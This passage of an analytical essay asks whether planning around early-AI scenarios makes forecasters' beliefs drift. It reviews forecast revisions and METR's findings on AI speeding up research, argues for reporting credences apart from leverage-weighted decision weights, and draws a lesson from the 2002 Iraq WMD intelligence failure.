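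The AI case is also harder to correct. Climate researchers could replace RCP8.5 once they found it implausible, but someone who plans around early AI because of its leverage may be right to continue after it has become less likely. If early work has four times the leverage of later work and her credence falls from 20% to 10%, the decision weight falls only from 50% to 31%. She would still have good reason to spend almost a third of her time on the scenario. Her colleagues would see her working on it much as before, and could learn that her estimate had halved only if she told them.

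## Whether AI timeline forecasts show the drift

Some AI forecasters tell their colleagues when their estimates change. A few have published their estimates for years and explained most of the changes, so researchers can look for belief drift in their records, although the forecasters kept the records for other reasons.

If acting on an early scenario raises people's credence in it, four patterns should appear. Forecasts should get shorter even when no new evidence has arrived. Forecasters should often revise towards earlier dates and rarely towards later ones. People who plan around early dates should expect AI sooner than equally informed people who don't. And when the planners are wrong, their dates should usually be too early. Other causes can produce all of these patterns, so finding one doesn't prove drift, but the clear absence of one is evidence against it.

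### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have left an unusually full record of their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues listed both men's past medians for AGI in their January 2026 correction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that both medians had shifted to dates about a year and a half earlier. The approximate dates in the last row are based on that shift.

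| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025, after *AI 2027* came out. In July, Lifland attributed his change to corrections to the team's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had been slowing some programmers down. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. These changes show that the two men could revise their forecasts towards later dates as well as earlier ones.

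A median also moves later as time passes without AGI. In the earlier example of a four-step project, AGI had a 41% chance of arriving in 2027, and the median arrival year was 2028. A forecaster who reached the start of 2028 and had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived would have to move her median to 2030. But this can explain little of Kokotajlo's move in 2025, since he can't have thought AGI had much chance of arriving that year.

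Kokotajlo's largest revision came before he had written any of his well-known scenarios. His median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, and "What 2026 Looks Like" followed in 2021. Both medians are rough, because Lifland inferred the 2070 date from a 30% probability Kokotajlo had given for 2040, and the 2030 date was for a "point of no return" that might come before AGI.

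Lifland comes closest to admitting drift. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He may have heard good arguments from them, deferred to them, or just got used to their dates. In 2021 he had guarded against such influence by assuming that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or had joined the field because they already held them.

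Even a long run of revisions towards earlier dates would be weak evidence of drift. If someone uses evidence well, the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probability, equals her present credence. So if her credence is now p, the chance that it will ever reach a higher value q is at most p/q. For example, a planner whose credence is 20% should have at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 60%. Even so, 60 out of 100 planners could make that move without misusing the evidence, because all 100 would have watched the same AI systems improve. Their revisions would be closer to one surprise than to 60 independent ones.

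### Evidence behind the shorter dates

In April 2026 the team also revised its forecasts for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They relied mainly on METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the longer record, but about every four months since 2024.

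A hundredfold increase takes almost four years at seven months per doubling, and just over two years at four months. A forecaster waiting for that increase should therefore bring her date forward by more than a year and a half, whether or not she has ever planned around it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, also found that progress had been faster since early 2024 than before.

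Groups with less reason to drift have shortened their forecasts too. On Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. AI Impacts asked researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The wait they expected was about 30% shorter in 2023 than in 2022, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Few of these people are likely to have planned their careers around an early date, so acting on a scenario can't explain most of the change, though hearing early dates repeated might explain some of it.

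Drift could still affect the parts of a forecast that nobody can measure. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this one judgement brings the date forward by about six months. The team also gave a little weight to the repeated claims of some AI company researchers they respected that automated AI research was coming soon. Giving this some weight is reasonable the first time, because there would be more reason for doubt if nobody at the companies expected it. Each repetition adds much less evidence, and a listener could easily give it too much weight.

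In August 2026 AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form:

months until Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would have given November 2027. He chose 5 partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so in this case deferring to others made his forecast later.

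AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose such numbers. They had tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the simple method's results before setting his uplift figures. The new forecasts were slightly shorter overall. But a reader pointed out in a comment to AI Futures Project that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

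The August update also made clear that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the team had not assumed consistently before. A forecast can therefore look shorter than the previous one because it no longer allows for slowdowns by governments or companies, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### The revision of November 2026

A much larger revision came three months later. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

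Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold and that the overall pace was about twice the historical rate. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

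When they wrote in the title of their post that the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 "after all", they could name the evidence that had moved them, and it had surprised them. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. This counts against the suspicion, which the title might raise, that they had been waiting for an excuse to return to their old date. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They had also moved their forecast later in 2025, when the evidence pointed that way, which suggests that they don't respond only to news they expect.

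It is harder to judge whether the evidence deserved so much weight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders who changed their forecasts because of the report were largely deferring to the few people who had seen the evidence. Several prominent people moved their forecasts earlier that month, but treating each revision as separate evidence would count METR's report several times.

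Evidence from other companies points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks, which favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

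Such disputes may become harder to settle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. As measurements become less informative, forecasters have to rely more on their own judgement, so drift would have more influence on the dates they predict.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that people should expect AI sooner, but worried that some were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the "baseline scenario" when it was only a possibility. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His worry closely matches the error this kind of planning could cause, but it is only an impression. Even if he is right, people may have overreacted to the report without having planned around 2027. He also thought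 that many of the revisions were overdue, because the AI companies had already described how fast they were moving. People who respond too slowly to evidence will revise in the same direction repeatedly, which can look like drift.

### Who expects AI soonest

People who work on early AI scenarios tend to give earlier dates than other experts. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The pooled answers to AI Impacts' surveys imply that the typical AI researcher saw a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

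Factors other than drift explain much of this gap. AI Impacts' last survey took place in 2023, and "all tasks" includes physical work and the hardest few per cent of jobs. The researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. A team recruited only from the latter group would have short timelines before its work began.

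Comparing people within the field helps a little. Greenblatt favours work on scenarios where AI arrives early, and he expects AI sooner than Ord does. But each man's forecast is a reason for his advice, so the two would differ even if neither had drifted. Comparing AI company researchers is no more useful, because those who expect AI soonest may also have seen the strongest unreleased systems.

Small changes are also hard to detect, because stated forecasts are unstable. In a discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a commenter who appears to be Greenblatt first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he put himself near Lifland and moved towards slightly later dates. He said his views were not very stable on reflection. Arguing one side seems to have moved the debaters' beliefs by only 3 to 6 percentage points, and a shift that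 small would be hard to find among revisions like his.

### Errors in both directions

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but AI Futures Project has graded the intermediate predictions in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story, and in August it put the figure at 70–90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder that the story expects at the start of 2027 would arrive in mid-2027:

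2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

Individual measures varied widely around the average. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story, but the prediction that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together did not seem to have come true. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores, data centre construction and other things that do not directly measure what AI can do in practice. Uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Someone from the *AI 2027* team replied that AI companies' revenue, which the team had graded at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded the prediction. By November the team thought that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the story. Only months earlier, uplift, a closely related measure, had seemed far behind the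 story, which suggests that neither estimate is very reliable.

For most of its first 16 months, then, the story was too fast. But its authors' median forecasts were later than the story's dates, so this doesn't mean their forecasts were too early. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. If coding automation comes in 2027, his forecast will have been too late.

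Greenblatt seems to have overestimated and then underestimated AI progress within about two years. He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress. It did not, and in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he then expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If METR is right, this was too low. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either.

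Other groups have also expected AI progress to come later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and superforecasters, has found that its experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. Lifland says he and the forecasting crowd "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge in 2022.

Some prominent forecasts look too early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Greenblatt gave the company's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true. METR reported in November 2026 that human researchers still controlled Anthropic's research and used AI mostly as an assistant. The prediction could still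 come true, but only with very rapid change. Drift is only one possible reason for such optimism, since Anthropic also raises money by convincing people that its technology will soon be powerful.

The records therefore show that forecasters sometimes revise towards later dates, and that people who plan for early AI do not always expect it too soon. Most of the shorter forecasts have plenty of evidence behind them, though drift could still have some effect on the judgements that connect evidence to dates. Planners do expect AI sooner than most other experts. Drift would produce this difference, but so would selection, in which people who already expect AI soon are more likely to become planners. Nobody knows what the planners would have believed if they had taken up other work.

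### A study that could measure the drift

Random assignment would supply the missing comparison. An experimenter could recruit people who follow AI but have never planned around a particular date, and privately ask each of them for the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. The experimenter would also ask them to forecast smaller developments over the next six months and pay them for accuracy, to give them a reason to answer carefully.

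A third of them, chosen at random, would then spend six weeks planning for automation by 2028. Another third would plan for automation in 2045. Each person in the remaining third would only read what one of the 2028 planners had written. All three groups would receive the same news about AI and answer the same questions at the end and again six months later.

Planners may discover good arguments for an early date, so the readers serve as a control group. They would see the same arguments as the planners, so if the planners' credence rose more, acting on the scenario would be the likely cause. The 2045 group would show whether planning for a late date makes people expect AI later.

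Suppose planning raises credence by 3 points more than reading does, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard formula then gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 3)² ≈ 174

Three groups of that size would need over 500 people, far more than a single AI safety organisation employs. Training programmes for junior researchers might be able to run a smaller version. When several applicants are equally suited to a project about AI arriving early, and would accept a different project, the programme could draw lots. It would have to record their forecasts before announcing the result, because winning a place on a project about AI arriving in 2028 may immediately change how likely someone thinks that date is.

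## Reporting probabilities apart from decision weights

Until someone runs a trial like that, people who plan around early AI can take an easier precaution by stating how likely they think a scenario is separately from how much of their effort it deserves. Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) is a good test case because it combines several kinds of estimate into one set of percentages that look like probabilities. It was published on the Substack of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

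Levin thinks people who discuss timelines should usually ask when the most important decisions about AI will come, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. He suggests they spread that importance over a range of years, then adjust it for how much difference their own work could make in each period. The result, which he calls a DIAL distribution ("Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage"), is a decision weight that uses importance in place of credence.

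### How 15% becomes 44%

Levin says he basically defers to Ryan Greenblatt on what AI will be able to do and when. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, and a 50% chance that it will by March 2031.

Decision importance is a different quantity from the probability of automation. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt put roughly 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Importance comes later than automation because people will still have decisions to make after AI has taken over AI research. If they avoid extinction, they will have to decide how to use what AI can do, and Levin counts those choices among the most important.

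He then adjusts for leverage. For much the same reasons Greenblatt gives for favouring early dates, he assumes that work does three times as much good if the decisions come before 2029 as it does if they come between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much if they come after 2036.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.450 | 44% |
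| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.133 | 13% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.033 | 100% |

A reader who remembers only the 44% might report that experts see a 44% chance of AI automating its own research before 2029. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gives Greenblatt's figure for the end of 2028 as perhaps 26%, so the misreading more than doubles the odds.

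A reader who knows about the multipliers and removes them gets back to 15%. That is also wrong as a probability of automation, this time because it is too low. Readers cannot calculate Greenblatt's credence from the final column, so anyone who publishes a DIAL distribution has to publish the credences beside it.

Using importance instead of credence also makes the method harder to adapt. Someone who gives automation by 2028 only a 5% chance can use that number to calculate an ordinary decision weight, but she can't use it to adjust this table, because Greenblatt judged importance directly and did not calculate it from his credences. She would have to come up with a new spread of importance herself.

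### The master's degree

Levin gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, she is comparing seven years of ordinary work with five years of work that is 40% more effective. The two options tie, since 5 × 1.4 = 7.

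Levin finds that the degree barely wins if she uses a whole distribution of dates, and wins more clearly if she uses decision importance. A simple version of the second comparison assumes that she achieves nothing while studying and that all the importance before 2029 falls in those two years. Up to the end of 2036, the two options are then worth

work at once: 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60

degree first: 1.4 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.63

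The degree comes out 5% ahead of starting work at once. Tripling the value of work before 2029 raises the total for starting at once to 0.90 and leaves the degree's at 0.63, which makes starting at once 43% better. Levin compares the early start to arriving at a fire immediately with a less powerful hose.

The reversal comes entirely from the multiplier of 3, and Levin warns that his multipliers may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He thinks the arguments for more extreme ratios are about as good as those for milder ones. The next table repeats the calculation with other values.

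| Multipliers for the four periods | Share before 2029 | Share after 2036 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 13% | Work at once, by 43% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 21% | Work at once, by 19% |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 28% | Work at once, by 7% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 40% | Degree, by 5% |
| 2/3, 1, 1, 1.5 | 9% | 52% | Degree, by 15% |

The headline share depends heavily on the multipliers. Milder ones that still favour early dates cut it from 44% to 24%, and the period after 2036 then gets more weight than the period before 2029. The advice about the degree is less sensitive, because working at once is the better choice whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2. The student therefore only needs to judge whether her work would be more than 20% more valuable in the early case, not whether 3 is the right multiplier.

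Even that is open to dispute, since Forethought argues that short timelines don't obviously give more leverage. If her work were worth only three-quarters as much in the early case, she should take the degree.

### Choosing leverage to fit a conclusion

Leverage is the easiest of these numbers to adjust to get a desired answer. If Levin's other multipliers stay fixed, raising the early multiplier from 1.7 to 3.9 raises the share for the years before 2029 from 30% to 50%, and both multipliers are defensible guesses. Events will eventually provide evidence for or against a credence, but nobody will ever observe how much good an hour of work would have done in the futures that didn't happen.

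Levin mentions that he is on a four-year leave from his own master's and will probably not go back, so his estimate agrees with a decision he had already made. He also doubts that the AI safety field's present effort is far from what his figures imply. His leave doesn't show that he picked the multipliers to suit his choice, and he says where they came from, but readers should still check what happens when the estimate changes.

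The same consideration can also be counted twice. Someone may rate early decisions as more important because early AI is more dangerous, then raise her estimate of her leverage in the early case for the same reason. She could write down a reason for each number and strike out any reason that appears under both. She could also fix a range for her leverage before calculating the result and report it at both ends.

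### What has to accompany a credence

A credence is firmer than a leverage estimate, but a bare percentage doesn't show what event is being forecast or what the forecast assumes. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, the leading AI company would be better off losing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. His 26% is for full automation, where losing the humans would slow the company down by only about 5%. Both forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down.

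The date of a forecast matters too. Greenblatt had put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 15%, and he raised it in February and March 2026, well before METR's November report on Anthropic. He moved back towards later dates in the week before he published, just because he had thought about it more. He still gives exact percentages because he expects rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his guesses slightly worse.

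A reported number can also leave unclear whose opinion it expresses. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke offered some model answers. One speaker thought for half an hour, put her own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030, but isn't sure she accepts all the framework's assumptions. Another defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. From each answer, a listener can judge how much new information she is getting, which she couldn't do from "median 2030" alone.

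Someone who has studied the question can give two figures, her independent impression and her all-things-considered view. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that the two "bleed into each other over time". This is a reason to write down the independent impression before reading other people's forecasts, because she may not be able to reconstruct it a year later.

A single probability can also misrepresent a group's views. If one author gives a scenario 40% and another gives it 4%, the average is 22%, which neither of them believes. Journalists did something similar when they attributed a single timeline to everyone who wrote *AI 2027*. Publishing each author's distribution lets readers see where the forecasts differ and overlap, and combine them in their own way.

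### Percentiles and plain words

A full distribution is too much for most conversations. In a discussion of Toby Ord's argument for broad timelines, one reader suggested giving the three dates by which the speaker thinks the event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening. American universities report applicants' test scores similarly, so many parents and teenagers are used to such ranges. For audiences that can handle more detail, the reader proposed adding the 5th and 95th percentiles.

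Ord divided Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AGI by US presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. That puts the dates by which AGI is 25%, 50% and 75% likely at about 2028, 2030 and the end of 2036. Someone who heard only "2030" would miss the roughly one-in-four chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2037.

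Three dates still leave half the probability outside their range. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were at one point 2027 and 2195. Subtracting one median from another can also mislead readers about the time between two events. Greenblatt's medians for when AI matters more to AI research than humans do, and for when AI beats top experts at nearly everything, are about 3.5 years apart. But Redwood Research gives his median for the time between the two events as only about 1.75 years, provided the first comes before 2035. Each step has a small chance of a very long delay, which pushes the later median out by more than the typical gap, so anyone planning for the interval needs a separate forecast of it.

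The person who had asked Ord how to talk to non-specialists thought three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of his acquaintances. Ord had suggested telling people that leading forecasters cannot exclude transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive by 2040. He wanted policymakers to have partial evidence even if it fell short of the standard for a scientific finding. His suggested wording is short and covers both early and late dates, but "cannot exclude" could mean 2% or 30%. Ord could be more exact by giving his own forecast of a 20% chance within five years and a 50% chance by 2038.

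### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Speakers often leave out such figures because they fear audiences will take uncertainty for incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a note that it was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

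Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people behind the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21.

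In one experiment, people trusted a number less when it was given as a range without a central figure, or as a figure followed by a plus-or-minus sign. This favours giving a median with the 25th and 75th percentiles. Words like "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that they signalled uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test in a live article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment figure. Those who saw a range considered the figure less certain but did not trust it detectably less.

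Later studies mostly had similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about how often COVID-19 sent older patients to hospital. Giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in its source. In a second study, 2,309 British participants read either an estimate of recent deaths or a projection for the coming week. Giving a range did not detectably reduce trust in either, even though people regarded the future as less certain.

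Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found none. However, 27 of the 28 experiments used invented news texts, according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report imprecise data*.

Averages can hide people who react in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs may also matter. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that people whose beliefs already fit the evidence will trust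 it less if the speaker admits uncertainty. A campaigner who is sure that AI is close might react that way to a reported probability of 20%. But Van der Bles and colleagues found no such interaction when they compared people with different attitudes to immigration.

Revealing disagreement among experts may hurt credibility more than revealing uncertainty about a number. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting a lack of consensus slightly lowered it (by 0.12). Publishing each author's forecast could therefore make a team a little less credible, but that seems worth accepting to avoid attributing to Lifland a date he doesn't believe.

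The most relevant experiment for a forecast like *AI 2027* tested how trust changes when a claim turns out wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 British adults imagined an official announcing a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective. The rest heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally until they learned that the best research put effectiveness nearer 40%. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement, ending 0.34 standard deviations lower than in the other group. The hedged announcement also differed in other ways, such as saying the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections, so the range alone may not explain the difference.

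### Why AI forecasts may be harder to convey

Most of these studies dealt with quantities that statisticians can measure, and even the projections of deaths were for only a week ahead. A credence about AI in 2028 rests largely on judgement. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about how to communicate this deeper, more subjective kind of uncertainty.

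When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed, perhaps because they had no other range to compare it with. This is discouraging for anyone whose range covers decades, since a listener might react to "between 2028 and 2050" much as she would to "between 2028 and 2032". Ord's presidential terms may help here by reminding listeners what else could change in the meantime.

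Warning people that a forecaster has low confidence can make some of them less cautious. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants made decisions from temperature forecasts, sometimes with a note that the forecaster had low confidence. Depending on how spread out the forecast was, 32–41% acted less cautiously with the note than without it. If Greenblatt tells officials that his views are unstable, some may conclude that they can ignore the danger. He would do better to add which way his views might shift and by how much.

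Even people who trust a number can repeat it without its label. If a document contains a 26%, a 15% and a 44%, a journalist may quote the 44% because the largest number makes the best headline. Forecasters could make this mistake less likely by expressing decision weights in other units, such as "I spend two days a week on this," which doesn't sound like a probability.

### Whether separate reporting reduces drift

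None of these experiments tested whether people who record credence and decision weight separately are less prone to belief drift, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The case for the practice therefore rests on reasoning. Recording both should prevent a planner from counting leverage twice, because she can look up her original 20% before the next round of planning. It should also help colleagues who would otherwise infer her beliefs from her plans.

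Reporting probabilities separately from decision weights probably won't stop the effects of arguing for a scenario or picturing it. The debaters' probabilities changed, and a researcher whose probability drifted the same way would honestly report the new figure as her credence. A written record would at least expose the change. If she moved from 20% to 30%, her odds would have risen by a factor of about 1.7, and a colleague could ask what evidence she had seen that was 1.7 times as likely if the scenario comes true as if it doesn't.

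The trial described earlier could test this by adding a group of planners who fill in a form every week, but it would need to be much larger. If planning raises credence by 3 points and the form prevents half of that, the experimenter has to detect a difference of 1.5 points, which takes about 700 people in each group instead of 174.

### A filled-in template

The form below is for an invented researcher. She set the leverage range before calculating the decision weight.

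| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, if governments don't deliberately slow it down |
| Independent impression | 15% |
| Deference | Raised by 5 points because Greenblatt gives about 26%; I have not checked his reasons |
| Credence | 20% all things considered; 25%, 50% and 75% chance by 2030, 2036 and 2050 |
| Leverage | An hour of my work does 3 times as much good if the claim is true as if it is false; plausible range 1.5 to 4 |
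| Decision weight | About two days in a five-day week; between one and a half and two and a half over the leverage range |
| Action chosen | Two days on safety tests that companies could use by 2028, three on longer research; no to the crash programme |

With a credence of 20% and triple leverage, the decision weight is again 43%. It would be 27% at the low end of her leverage range and 50% at the high end, so even her highest estimate wouldn't justify spending most of the week on 2028. A critic who thinks the leverage is 1 can change that entry, get 20%, and recommend one day a week without disputing her forecast.

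She turned down the crash programme using her credence of 20%, because using the 43% would have counted the leverage twice.

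## How organizations keep a planning assumption from becoming a belief

A researcher can fill in such a form carefully and still work from a premise that somebody else chose years ago. Organisations build on their earlier work, so last year's guess can easily become the starting point for new work. American intelligence agencies have unusually detailed rules to prevent this, because they once got something very important wrong.

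### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and no substantial stockpiles. The WMD Commission (2005), which investigated the failure, told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

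The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of the estimate accepts that the analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered a much larger nuclear programme than they had suspected. With little new information, the analysts supposed that Iraq was probably still hiding weapons. The commission found that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and they took a lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. When Iraq said it wanted some aluminium tubes for rockets, they called this a cover story, although the tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

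Nobody recorded the analysts' probabilities over the years, so we can't tell how much their confidence rose. They had also thought the weapons likely from the start, unlike someone who plans around a scenario they consider 20% likely.

In a part of the case closer to the AI problem, analysts said they had leaned towards worst-case analysis because American troops would soon have to face whatever weapons Iraq had. That danger would have been a good reason to issue protective suits, but it had no bearing on whether the weapons existed. The analysts didn't tell the estimate's readers about this leaning, so the readers couldn't allow for it. By contrast, when the CIA's Counterterrorism Center wrote about possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, it warned readers that it had been aggressive in drawing connections.

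The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Critics in the Senate did not think it was a coincidence that the errors all went in one direction while senior officials were publicly making the case for war. The commission relied partly on the analysts' own denials, which are weak evidence because people may not notice what has influenced them.

### Judgements built on judgements

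The commission used the term "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. The 500-tonne figure rested largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks and on how much it could have produced. Analysts then judged that Iraq had added much of this stockpile in the past year, because satellite images seemed to show chemical weapons moving through ammunition depots. The analysts didn't know that the agencies had more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the additional images.

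Layering also spread from one subject to another. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Then they received reports of mobile biological weapons facilities, which a source code-named Curveball had made up, and reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

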